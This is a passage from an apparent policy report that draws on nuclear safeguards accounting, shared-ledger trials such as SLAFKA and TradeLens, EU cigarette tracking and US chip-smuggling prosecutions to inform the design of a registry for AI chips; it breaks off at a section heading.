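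The operator records each change in its nuclear material in a ledger, and the national authority sends the entries to the IAEA as inventory change reports. Each entry names the batch and gives its weight, the date and, for a transfer, the areas it left and entered. A code shows whether the operator measured the batch or copied another site's figure. A chip registry could use a similar code to show whether a buyer read the identifiers on the chips or copied them from the packing list.

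About once a year the operator takes a physical inventory, measuring all the nuclear material in the area, and inspectors verify it. They count containers, weigh them, use radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. At a large plant this can take ten inspectors one to two weeks. Between inventories, inspectors rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. If a seal is intact, the last measurement of the contents is still valid.

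Like a hash tree, a seal reveals tampering but does not prevent it. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governance devices on AI chips should also reveal tampering but need not be tamper-proof. This seems realistic when the suspected cheat may be a government with its own laboratories.

How often inspectors visit depends on how fast someone could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds and one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel. Inspections typically take place every one, three or twelve months. According to Baker, the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and its verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million.

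### A balance with 6 kilograms missing

At each physical inventory, the operator compares what the ledger implies with what is there:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. In the right-hand column, someone steals 8 kg of the plutonium product and records it as waste.

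| Plutonium over one year (kg) | Honest accounts | 8 kg stolen and recorded as waste |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 60 | 60 |
| Additions, in used fuel | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removals, as product | 970 | 962 |
| Removals, as waste | 15 | 23 |
| What the ledger implies is left | 75 | 75 |
| Closing inventory, measured | 69 | 69 |
| Material unaccounted for | 6 | 6 |

The 8 kg is the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. Critics think both figures are too high. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by NRDC, an American environmental group, that a 20-kiloton weapon needs 3 to 6 kg of plutonium, depending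 on its makers' skill.

In the honest column, 6 kg is missing although nobody took anything, because no plant can weigh plutonium in solution, powder and sludge exactly. The IAEA expects a material balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant to have an error of about 1 per cent (one standard deviation). On a throughput of 1,000 kg that is 10 kg, so a shortfall of 6 kg is unremarkable.

If inspectors investigate only shortfalls that an honest plant would exceed one year in twenty, the alarm threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or 16.5 kg. If a thief takes 8 kg without altering the records, the measured shortfall has only about a 20 per cent chance of exceeding that threshold. The theft would have to be about 33 kg, or four significant quantities, for a 95 per cent chance of detection. At the same percentage error, the test has a 95 per cent chance of detecting an 8 kg theft only in plants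 that handle less than about 240 kg a year.

Adding up several years' results makes theft easier to detect if the measurement errors are random. Over four years, thefts of 8 kg a year come to 32 kg, while the standard deviation only doubles to 20 kg, so the chance of an alarm rises to nearly half. Adding up the years doesn't help if an instrument errs in the same direction every year, because the total error then grows as fast as the total stolen.

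The thief in the right-hand column hides the theft even better, because the balance is the same as in the honest column. Only an inspector who samples the waste could find that it holds 15 kg of plutonium instead of 23.

These difficulties arise with material that operators have to weigh. Where an area holds only whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects the unaccounted amount to be zero and investigates any other amount.

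### Tokai's missing 206 kilograms

In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that a reprocessing plant at Tokai had received 206 kg less plutonium than expected since opening in 1977, a gap of nearly 26 significant quantities. This was a shipper/receiver difference. Power stations had calculated how much plutonium was in the used fuel they sent, and the plant measured the amount after dissolving the fuel.

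MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (April 2003), a report from Japan's science ministry, explained 147 kg of a plutonium shortfall at the Tokai reprocessing plant. Of this, 106 kg had not dissolved and was rinsed off a filter into the waste tanks, bypassing the tank where the plant measured incoming plutonium. Another 29 kg had decayed before the plant measured it, in years when the accounts did not allow for decay. The last 12 kg had stuck to the metal tubes that once held the fuel. Engineers found it with a neutron detector they had developed with Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

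That left 59 kg unaccounted for, about 0.9 per cent of the plutonium the plant had handled. The ministry considered this a reasonable margin of error, and the IAEA agreed. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), the ministry said there was no fear that anyone had taken plutonium out of the plant. The explanation is credible, since analysts found most of the missing plutonium in the waste. But 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, so the balance alone could not have ruled out theft. The IAEA's confidence also rested on its seals, cameras and inspections.

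The correction took a long time, even though Japan was cooperative and everyone knew about the material. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977, agreed with Japan in 1996 to sample the waste tanks, and told Japan in 1998 that its results differed from the operator's. The ministry conceded that it should have acted faster. A separate gap at Tokai had a similar cause. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) describes about 70 kg of plutonium that had settled as dust inside 17 glove boxes on a fuel production line.

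### North Korea's waste did not match its plutonium

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and the country sent the IAEA its first report of nuclear material on 4 May. It presented inspectors with plutonium and waste solutions from its Radiochemical Laboratory. According to the IAEA, North Korea said they came from a reprocessing campaign in 1990.

IAEA inspectors in North Korea sampled both the separated plutonium and the waste. Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, and the product and waste from one batch of fuel should contain matching mixtures. These did not match, so North Korea had probably separated plutonium that it had not declared. The IAEA could not tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

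More waste might have settled the question. According to an account hosted by the United Nations, American satellite pictures showed two structures that North Korea had left out of its report, of a kind usually used to store nuclear waste. Planted trees and other camouflage disguised them. North Korea called them military installations and refused entry. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, formally demanded a special inspection, which the agreement allowed. North Korea rejected that too, although the IAEA's board backed Blix on 25 February 1993.

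At the end of 2002, North Korea disabled the IAEA's seals and cameras. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* noted that the agency had still not been able to verify North Korea's 1992 declaration. North Korea then left the NPT, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

By measuring the declared material, the inspectors discovered within a few months that there was undeclared material too, because plutonium carries physical traces of its past. This showed that the list was incomplete, but the inspectors had no way to complete it.

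### What inspectors did not see in Iraq

Inspectors had visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. They saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, all of which Iraq had declared. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) estimated that these areas covered not much more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but nobody had given the inspectors hard information.

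After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers there. On the second inspection, Iraqis removed material after the chief inspector had ordered them not to, and the team had photographs of it. The IAEA concluded that Iraq had been enriching uranium in an undeclared programme that used magnets to separate the isotopes. A record of an IAEA meeting that year shows that Iraq had also made and separated plutonium inside safeguarded facilities. Iraq replied that the amount was insignificant and the work experimental.

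The accounts of declared material gave little hint of Iraq's main programme because Iraq had left it out of them. Baker counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the NPT, and finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the standard agreements. This record may mean that accounting deters theft at declared sites, which would be a real success, but states that cheated usually built secret facilities instead. Iraq did plan to divert declared uranium after it invaded Kuwait, and gave up only when bombing destroyed equipment it needed.

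### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997 in response to the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear program. It is a model agreement that states sign in addition to their existing safeguards agreement. Before the protocol, the IAEA had mainly checked that the figures states declared were true. The protocol also gave it ways to check that their declarations were complete.

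A state under the protocol must report many places even if they hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge factories, research sites and every building on the same site as a nuclear facility. Inspectors can visit these with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice when they are already inspecting the site. With some exceptions, they can also take environmental samples anywhere in the country. They wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for particles of uranium or plutonium, which are hard to clean away. In Iran, these samples revealed processed uranium at three undeclared locations.

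The IAEA still depends on others to tell it where to take swipe samples. Baker found four states (Iraq, Syria, North Korea and Iran) where it had investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In all but Iraq, it did so mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence agencies. Evaluations under the Additional Protocol are also slow. In its report for 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol had undeclared material. Baker considers the protocol largely successful but nearly untested, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under it.

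Its weakness is that every state had to ratify it, and many have not. The negotiators of the original agreements in the early 1970s thought wide access for inspectors was politically unacceptable, and expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants. Baker therefore advises anyone setting up a verification system for AI to start small but write in powers that can grow. For a chip registry, that would mean a right to inspect undeclared sites from the first day, even if nobody used it for years.

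### Safeguards beside a transparency log

Under nuclear safeguards, the shipper and receiver report every transfer separately, whereas the toy chip log records a sale in one entry. The IAEA matches the two sets of reports and tells states the results twice a year. Matching reveals any shipment without a receipt and its last known holder.

A chip registry should record dispatch and receipt separately, as nuclear accounting does. If it records a sale only once buyer and seller have both signed, a shipment that goes astray leaves no entry. With separate entries, a dispatch still unmatched after a week would be reason enough to ask what happened. Matching would work less well against a smuggler and its front company than it does between nuclear shippers and receivers, who often answer to different governments.

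States report to the IAEA in confidence, and the agency said in 1998 that no government had ever complained of a leak. The operator, the state and the IAEA each have a copy of the records, so if one copy were changed, it would no longer match the others. A government can make its operators rewrite their books, but it cannot withdraw reports it has already sent to the IAEA. Corrections must name the earlier entry they amend, much as they would in an append-only log. Japan followed this process when it revised Tokai's past reports.

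Outsiders cannot check any of this because they see only the IAEA's conclusions and whatever a state chooses to publish. CNIC's *Data*, a table from a Japanese citizens' group, gives some of Japan's figures for 2004. At one facility, 5.9 kg of plutonium went into retained waste, 4.3 kg came back out, 1.6 kg decayed and 1.0 kg was unaccounted for. Readers cannot tell whether Japan gave the IAEA the same figures. A signed tree head over the reports would show whether they match, and a prototype called SLAFKA has already put nuclear accounts on a shared ledger. The tree head would not show whether the recorded weights were correct.

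Somebody has to measure the physical object to verify a nuclear account or a chip entry, because the record only describes something that is elsewhere. Certificate logs don't have this problem because they contain the certificate itself, which is what the browser checks. False descriptions can still be useful evidence. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration. A detailed false account gives investigators more to test than no account does, and an append-only log would prevent anyone from secretly revising it.

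Browsers immediately reject an unlogged certificate, whereas the NPT lists no penalties. The IAEA can withdraw assistance, suspend a state's membership privileges and report the state to the Security Council, where governments decide what to do. The treaty's stronger sanction applies before a sale, because members may not supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards. Sellers are therefore the closest equivalent to browsers, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes giving chip sellers the same role by barring exports to countries without a certified system of AI regulation. Such a rule works only on states that have to buy from abroad. North Korea made its own plutonium, but few countries could make their own advanced AI chips.

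### Where chips are easier to account for

Chips are counted as individual items, so measurement error is never in dispute. If a data centre starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 4,000, ships 1,500 and counts 22,380 at the end, then 20,000 + 4,000 − 1,500 − 22,380 = 120 chips are unaccounted for. Staff might have thrown away broken chips without reporting them, but an inspector can demand the identifiers of all 120 and a reason for each, which was impossible for the 59 kg unaccounted for at Tokai.

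The IAEA warns that an operator may borrow material from another plant for the day of an inspection, or replace removed material with dummies. Chip identifiers would also help detect both. The registry would list a borrowed chip's identifier at another site, and a dummy would have no identifier or a copied one. This works only if inspectors read the identifier in the silicon rather than on the label, at least for the chips they sample at random.

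Chip production is also easier to monitor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that each type of equipment on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Baker suggests putting instruments on chip-making machines to count output and watching every factory exit. The United States and the Soviet Union watched the exits at a few missile plants, each posting 30 monitors who lived nearby and checked what came out without going inside.

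Safeguards can protect commercial secrets in a similar way. A state can ask the IAEA to draw a special material balance area around a sensitive process. Inspectors then account for what enters and leaves without watching the process itself. A cloud company could ask for the same treatment of its server halls, but inspectors would need one full inventory at the start to count the chips already inside.

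Baker combines such measures into a scheme with at least five layers of detection against hidden chips, and considers it likely to be reliable. That estimate is fair for chips that leave a monitored factory, but weaker for the other layers, which include satellite images, informers and inspections at undeclared sites. States widely accepted nuclear inspections at undeclared sites only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb.

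### Where chips are harder

Inspectors can wipe surfaces to collect traces of nuclear material, but a hidden store of chips leaves no such traces. Baker sees no obvious equivalent of this environmental sampling for AI. Running chips do give off heat, and Ansari notes that infrared images could reveal undeclared data centres. But power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation, and chips stored in a warehouse use no power.

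A significant quantity of plutonium metal would fit in a coffee mug, whereas 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers at eight chips each. This difference in size matters less than it seems, because smugglers can move chips a few at a time through many intermediaries and collect them at the destination.

Resale makes chips harder to account for than nuclear material. The IAEA takes inventories at roughly 700 facilities, whose operators do not sell plutonium to dealers. Chips pass through distributors, server builders and resellers, any of which may close before an inspection. Baker would allow data-centre chips only in declared factories, data centres, storage sites and disposal plants, or briefly in transit between them. Possession anywhere else would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove how the chip got there. The rule would need an exception for ordinary graphics cards, and smugglers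 would try to exploit it.

Remote use of chips has no nuclear parallel. Making a bomb requires moving material out of the declared plant, and the material balance detects that removal. A company barred from buying chips can rent them over the internet, and the chip count will still be correct because no chip has moved. Accounting can establish who holds the chips, but finding out who uses them requires the cloud provider's customer records or some check on the computation.

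A diverted chip is also useful as soon as somebody plugs it in, whereas turning the plutonium in used fuel into a weapon would take months, which gives inspectors time to notice a theft. However, chips go out of date within years, while plutonium lasts for millennia. Baker suggests that owners could store old chips under supervision until they are obsolete, so that inspectors wouldn't have to witness their destruction. A registry can also stop tracking obsolete chips, although their owners might still combine large numbers of them.

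The significant quantity may be the hardest thing to copy. The IAEA can plan its inspections around 8 kg because the physics of a bomb does not change. Baker assumed in 2023 that a serious violation of a chip agreement would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, citing as a reference point a Google model trained on about 6,000 chips over two months. Newer chips do more work and better methods need less computation, so any such number goes out of date quickly. Members of an agreement would have to renegotiate it every few years, and each time some of them would gain from setting it higher.

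## Shared records for nuclear material, shipping containers and cigarettes

The separate copies of a nuclear plant's accounts reveal a secret change only if somebody compares them. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2020 that Finland's regulator, the European Commission and the IAEA did not compare the balances in their databases, so an error could go unnoticed for a long time.

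One remedy is for all the parties to keep a single shared record. Finland's nuclear regulator tested this for reactor fuel, the shipping company Maersk tried it for containers, and the EU has done it for cigarettes since 2019. The nuclear and shipping projects used permissioned blockchains, which work differently from transparency logs.

### Agreement before an entry counts

A blockchain stores entries in blocks, each of which contains the hash of the previous block. In a permissioned blockchain, only approved members can take part, and some or all of them run a node, a computer with a copy of the ledger. To add an entry, a member sends it to the nodes that serve as endorsers under the agreed rules. The endorsers check the entry against those rules, and if enough of them approve, every node adds it to its copy. The members write many of the rules as programs called smart contracts, which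 run identically on all the nodes.

Suppose the distributor in the toy chip log passed chip A-017 to the cloud firm in March but tries to sell it again in July. On a permissioned blockchain, the endorsers would see that the reseller now holds the chip and refuse the sale. In a transparency log, a single operator decides what goes in. A careful operator would run the same check, much as certificate logs check that a certificate's signatures lead back to a known authority. If the operator skipped the check, the false sale would go into the log, but a reader who compared the entries could later show that the distributor had sold a chip it no longer held.

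Both designs can rule out a split view, a guarantee that *Permissionless Blockchains and Secure Logging* (2019) calls non-equivocation. Permissioned blockchains can get it from Byzantine fault tolerance, which DSHR's Blog (2021) describes as a well-established and fairly efficient way for nodes to confirm that they have all reached the same result. With ten members, the standard methods need seven votes and still work if three members lie. A log whose readers require signatures from seven of ten witnesses can also tolerate three lying witnesses. But the log's operator can halt it alone by refusing to add entries, and the witnesses approve something different from what the blockchain's members approve.

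| | Permissioned blockchain with ten members | Transparency log with one operator and ten witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether an entry goes in | The members, by vote | The operator |
| What the ten check | Whether the entry obeys the rules | Whether the new tree head extends the old one |
| What each of the ten stores | The ledger | The last tree head it signed |
| Who can catch an entry that breaks the rules | Members, before it counts | Readers, afterwards |
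| Dishonest parties needed for a split view, at seven approvals | 4 members | The operator and 4 witnesses |
| Refusals that halt the record, at seven approvals | 4 members | The operator alone, or 4 witnesses |

Voting helps enforce any rule that a computer can check, such as one holder per chip. But endorsers normally have to see the entries they vote on, which governments may not accept for chip purchases, and the members must settle the rules before the first entry. A log needs much less agreement to start. DSHR's Blog calls Merkle trees a more secure way than blockchains to build a trustworthy public database. That seems right for records that outsiders need to check, since a permissioned blockchain mainly reassures its own members. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2020) likewise thought the computing needed for consensus was unwarranted for most companies.

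### SLAFKA and Finland's spent fuel

SLAFKA is a prototype ledger for nuclear material. The Stimson Center, Finland's nuclear regulator STUK and the University of New South Wales began work on it in 2019 and demonstrated it in Helsinki on 10 March 2020. Its name means "shared ledger SAFKA", after STUK's existing database.

STUK had practical reasons for trying it. Its staff matched shipments to receipts by manually running a script, which worked only when both ends were in Finland. Nuclear operators sent their reports to the European Commission by unencrypted email. Finland was also building a repository more than 400 metres underground to take in spent fuel for about a century. Nobody can inspect the fuel once it is down there, so the records will be the only account of what the repository holds, which is a strong case for making them tamper-evident.

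The ledger's six participants were fictional, and no nuclear company put its real accounts on it. The participants were two power companies, the repository's operator, and three regulators modelled on STUK, the European Commission's nuclear inspectorate and the IAEA. The team built the ledger with Hyperledger Fabric, open-source software for permissioned blockchains.

Each record listed the identifier, owner, location, container and contents by weight of a batch of material, and whether the weight was measured or estimated. To ship a batch within the country, the holder named the recipient, and the ledger marked the batch as in transit. The recipient then entered a receipt, which changed only the owner and location. If the recipient measured a different weight, it had to enter that as a separate remeasurement, so differences like Tokai's would stay on the record.

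The ledger could not delete the record of a batch exported from Finland, so the team made the Finnish regulator the batch's nominal owner and replaced its location with a country code. A chip registry would need a similar workaround for chips that go to a country outside the agreement.

The most useful feature for a chip registry to copy is SLAFKA's "verified" flag, which the software reset to false each time a holder moved or changed a batch of nuclear material. According to the Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Tutorial*, only the regulator could set the flag back to true, after physically inspecting the batch. In a chip registry, such a flag would let any authorised reader see whether an inspector had seen a chip since it last changed hands.

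The trial showed that one ledger could give different readers different views. Holders saw their own batches and those on the way to them. Regulators saw every batch, although the participant standing in for the IAEA did not see exact positions within a site. In real use, inspectors could follow changes as operators entered them instead of waiting 30 to 60 days for a report. Operators now check their figures before reporting once a month, so it is unclear which entry on a live ledger would legally count as the official report. The team suggested that a company could track daily movements on a private ledger and post the reconciled figures to the shared one.

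The team acknowledged that only the node proposing a transaction confirmed its validity, so a node could in theory approve its own invalid entries. SLAFKA therefore ran on blockchain software without testing agreement between members, which is the main reason to use such software. The team left this out partly because nobody had yet worked out who should have to approve what, a question that governments designing a chip ledger would also have to settle. The team also noted that the prototype covered only one country, had no serious security and did not handle reports under the Additional Protocol. It remained unclear whether the benefits would outweigh the cost.

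The team also pointed out that wrong data on a blockchain is still wrong, and that inspectors would still have to visit. A blockchain can help show that data hasn't changed since it was registered, but not that it was correct in the first place. Elina Martikka, STUK's head of international cooperation, overstated this in a quote in the Stimson Center's *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control*, saying that with blockchain "authorities can verify that registered data is correct and unchanged".

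### TradeLens and the rivals who joined

Maersk and IBM launched TradeLens in 2018 to replace the paper documents and separate databases used in container shipping. Dozens of organisations can handle a single shipment. *Managing a blockchain-based platform ecosystem for industry-wide adoption* (2022), a case study based on 24 interviews, quotes a manager at the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev on customs officers who insist on black ink. If the stamp on a document is blue, they seize the container, and the port charges $150 a day for storage until a corrected document arrives by post.

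Shipping lines that joined could run a node, which held a copy of the ledger and checked new entries. Ports, customs offices and cargo owners used the system without running one. Each line had its own channel, a part of the ledger shared only with the nodes in that channel, so competitors could not read one another's customer data. Sensitive documents stayed on a single node, and the ledger stored only their hashes. These restrictions protected trade secrets, but they also meant that fewer companies could check any given entry than had joined the system.

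By the end, TradeLens had more than 300 members and handled information on over 65 per cent of containerised trade, according to Global Trade Review's *Maersk and IBM pull the plug on TradeLens*. Ken Lyon, an adviser at the logistics research firm Ti Insight, put its totals at almost 4 billion events and more than 70 million containers. On 29 November 2022, Maersk (2022) announced that the platform would close, and planned to take it offline by the end of March 2023. The company said that TradeLens was not commercially viable because the necessary "full global industry collaboration" had not come about.

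TradeLens, IBM and Maersk's shipping blockchain, is often said to have struggled because rivals would not join a record controlled by a competitor. For 2018, this is largely true. CoinDesk's *IBM and Maersk Struggle to Sign Partners to Shipping Blockchain* reported that only one other carrier, Pacific International Lines, had joined in the first ten months. Hapag-Lloyd's chief executive, Rolf Habben Jansen, thought the technology could be good but wanted the whole industry to govern it, according to The Register (2018). Marvin Erdly, who led TradeLens for IBM, conceded that Maersk's prominent role was a worry. A Maersk manager recalled outsiders asking, "Why should I join something that IBM has built for Maersk?"

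Maersk responded by moving TradeLens to a subsidiary with its own staff and systems, which was supposed to treat Maersk like any other customer, and by setting up an advisory board of users. Zim then joined in April 2019, according to FreightWaves' *TradeLens global data-sharing platform shuttering*. MSC and CMA CGM followed a month later, and Ocean Network Express and Hapag-Lloyd signed up in July. Five of the world's six largest carriers eventually took part. In PierNext's *The closure of TradeLens*, the software entrepreneur Andrés Garrido says MSC and CMA CGM joined because of changes to the platform's incentives and governance.

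Carriers that joined TradeLens did not supply data right away. MSC and CMA CGM finished connecting their systems only in October 2020, when they also became validators on the network, according to IBM's *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers* (2020). Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express took until June 2021, nearly two years after they signed up, according to IBM's *Hapag Lloyd and Ocean Network Express Complete TradeLens Integration* (2021). A TradeLens executive blamed the delays on matching each company's data formats. Lingering distrust may also have slowed the companies. Hapag-Lloyd also backed a competing network, GSBN, alongside China's COSCO.

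Rivalry therefore explains the slow start much better than the closure, which came after most of the big carriers had joined. TradeLens lacked customers who would pay. Garrido notes that it had not won over cargo owners or freight forwarders, the firms that arrange transport for them. Bertrand Chen, GSBN's chief executive, regarded the closure as a business failure rather than a failure of blockchain, according to Ledger Insights' *Shipping network GSBN responds to TradeLens blockchain shutdown*. Chen was promoting a competing blockchain, but was also "super impressed" by the network TradeLens had built.

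The main study of the failure, Najati's *Exploring the failure factors of blockchain adopting projects* (2025), puts more weight on distrust. Najati interviewed twelve people from industry, consulting and universities in 2023 and 2024. They mentioned reluctance to hand data to a profit-making company, high costs, complicated software and a weak business model. But Najati recruited them through LinkedIn after the platform had closed, and they disagreed about basic points. One called the governance too rigid, while another said nobody was in charge. The study is better evidence of the range of complaints than of which one was decisive.

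TradeLens also had no relying party, because no port refused unrecorded containers the way browsers reject unlogged certificates. Ships carried containers whether or not anyone had entered them in the ledger, and several customs authorities still demanded stamped paper, so companies that joined often had to do the paperwork anyway. A chip registry could avoid this weakness if sellers, cloud companies or customs officers refused unregistered chips. It would also need funding that didn't depend on its users' enthusiasm. TradeLens promised to keep its hashes indefinitely, but the company behind it abandoned it after about four years.

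### The EU's code on every cigarette pack

The EU made participation in its tobacco tracking system compulsory. Since 2019, each cigarette pack, carton and pallet in the system has carried its own alphanumeric code. Companies must record the packs in near real time from the factory to the last firm before the shop. *How can tracking and tracing systems give us a look* notes that the system includes deliveries to individual shops but not sales to smokers. The system has covered all other tobacco products since 2024.

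The law bars cigarette manufacturers from much of the record because of their past involvement in smuggling. In *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* (2018), Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell estimated that about two-thirds of illicit cigarettes are tobacco companies' own products, and concluded that the companies were still involved in smuggling. An international treaty against illicit tobacco forbids governments from delegating tracking to the industry. Philip Morris International nevertheless adapted its pack-marking system, Codentify, to meet the tracking requirements and licensed it to its main competitors.

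Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/574* (2018), each member state appoints an independent company to generate the codes for cigarette packs. The manufacturer orders codes from this issuer, which also sends them to the database, so the list of valid codes does not depend on the manufacturer. Chips currently have no such safeguard. The factory that makes a chip also burns in its identifier, so if it made unreported chips, nobody else would know those identifiers existed.

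Manufacturers and importers must store their tracking data in primary repositories run by outside providers. A secondary repository combines all the data for the authorities. Outside suppliers also provide anti-tampering devices, which record code checks on the production line so that the manufacturer can't alter the results later.

Article 35 of the regulation requires code issuers, repository providers, suppliers of anti-tampering devices and their subcontractors to be independent and impartial. The first criterion is independence from the tobacco industry. The health groups SFP and ECL had argued in their *SFP ECL position paper on tracking and tracing* (2018) that the industry should be defined to include every commercial business in the tobacco supply chain. A companion regulation (European Commission, 2018) also lets the Commission withdraw its approval of a storage provider that fails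 a reassessment.

The independence test matters because manufacturers sign the contracts with the companies that store their data. Outsiders get no tree head that would let them check whether a storage provider has altered an entry. They have to trust the legal test, the regulators who apply it and the comparison between the two sets of databases. An append-only log would add, at little cost, a check that works even if the test fails. But with a log and no independence test, manufacturers would still control the code lists.

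### Whether the codes reduced smuggling

Nobody knows whether the system has reduced the illicit trade. The European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026) found no reliable, independent estimate of the size of the illicit market. Only four member states had official data for estimating it. Others relied on studies paid for by the industry, such as KPMG's annual report for a tobacco manufacturer, which the auditors advise treating with caution. Seizures are a poor measure of smuggling because they rise when customs enforcement improves as well as when smuggling grows. The Commission has not systematically assessed the effect of EU and national measures.

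The European Commission's own *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive (2014/40/EU)* (2026) is more positive. According to ITSA, a trade body for the tax-stamp industry, it credits the codes with giving authorities "unprecedented visibility" of the legal supply chain. ITSA objects that illicit trade is growing. Its members sell an alternative, which is a reason to discount the objection somewhat, but the Commission's praise concerns only the legal chain. Agence Europe's *Tobacco control framework must evolve to respond to market developments* reports that the evaluation lists stronger traceability among its priorities.

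Much of the illicit trade now bypasses the codes. The auditors report that authorities have found illegal cigarette factories in almost every member state. One that Belgian authorities dismantled in 2025 had four production lines running day and night. Cigarettes from such factories never enter the database, and EU tracing rules do not cover the raw tobacco or the machines used to make them. Tracking legal packs may have encouraged criminals to make their own, although the audit does not establish this. In July 2025 the Commission proposed closer monitoring of raw tobacco, but not of machinery, filters or paper. The proposal had not been adopted by May 2026.

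Secret factories are a smaller risk for a chip registry than for a cigarette tracking system, but losing track of products after the last recorded sale is a larger one. A cigarette is usually smoked soon after it leaves the system at the shop, while a chip remains useful for years.

Authorities also often fail to share the information they have. The auditors looked at ten seizures in each of four countries and found that officials had shared information with another member state in only 14 of the 40 cases. Governments that trust one another less than EU members do might share even less through a chip registry, unless its rules gave every party direct access to the entries it needed.

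### The person with the scanner

Shared control protected the nuclear, shipping and tobacco records against tampering by any single keeper, but all three systems depended on someone at a plant, port or warehouse to report truthfully what was there. A SLAFKA operator could enter a false weight, and every node would store it. The EU's independence test covers the firms that issue codes and store data, but the people who scan pallets in warehouses work for the businesses selling the cigarettes.

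Even honest reports can mislead if their wording is vague. An executive at MSC told the case study's interviewers that "a vessel has arrived" might mean the ship was at its berth, waiting outside the port, or still 12 hours away in the mouth of a river. A chip registry would need a rule for whether a chip arrives when the crate reaches the loading dock, when someone opens it, or when the chip first runs in a server.

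Scanning also depends on a reliable link between the code and the object. Someone can copy a printed code onto another pack, so the EU separately requires a tamper-proof security feature with visible and invisible elements (European Commission, 2018). When a warehouse scans the code on a pallet, the system records the movement of all the packs listed as inside, although nobody has looked at them. Dealers in AI chips would be tempted to scan only the label on a server's case, because a server usually holds eight chips and reading the identifier in each chip's silicon takes time. If someone had removed the chips before the server was sold, dealers who later scanned the label in good faith would record chips that were no longer there.

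## What a log would have caught in known chip-smuggling cases

Two American prosecutions describe in detail how smugglers used swapped labels and unreported transfers to get AI chips into China. In a third case, TSMC made dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip package, for a company that allegedly passed them to Huawei. In all three cases, we can work out who made each false record, roughly when, and whether someone reading a tamper-evident log would have noticed.

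### Nvidia chips shipped as adapters

In December 2025 the US government announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty that October. They had received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. The Wire China reports that two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty. The allegations against them come from sworn statements by two Commerce Department agents.

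Straw buyers ordered the chips, claiming they were for customers in the United States or in countries such as Taiwan and Thailand, and had them sent to warehouses in New York and New Jersey. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025) describes a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". Gong allegedly used it to send workers to cover Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for "Sandkyan", a brand that apparently doesn't exist. New labels on the boxes carried new serial numbers. A New York shipping company then told US customs that the exports were "adapter group" or something similar, needed no licence, and were going to an air freight facility near Toronto. The filings listed a Colorado company as the exporter, but its address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it.

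Agents learned of the New Jersey warehouse on 10 May 2025 from an informant at the logistics company that leased it. Two days later an undercover agent watched the relabelling, and the government then removed more than $30 million of goods. Agents searched the government's export database that month and found false adapter filings dating back to 12 March, which no one had questioned in two months.

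The owners thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips and paid $1 million to get them back. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), members of the network discussed inventing a purchase history after they learned that the government had the chips. On 6 June, one of them circulated a document that dated the orders between 3 March and 7 May, with a note that somebody still had to fill in the matching contracts and invoices. It also described one company in the chain as a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS", the US export-control agency. The next day Yuan, who ran the firm that might pose as the customer, allegedly objected that the "time is wrong" on some of the documents and that the manipulation would be obvious.

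On 3 June agents found a separate batch of 85 older Nvidia chips at another New Jersey warehouse, with a packing slip for a German company. After their visit the network changed the papers, the shipment moved to a different freight forwarder, and by 6 June the same chips were booked on a flight to Taipei.

### Dummy servers for the inspectors

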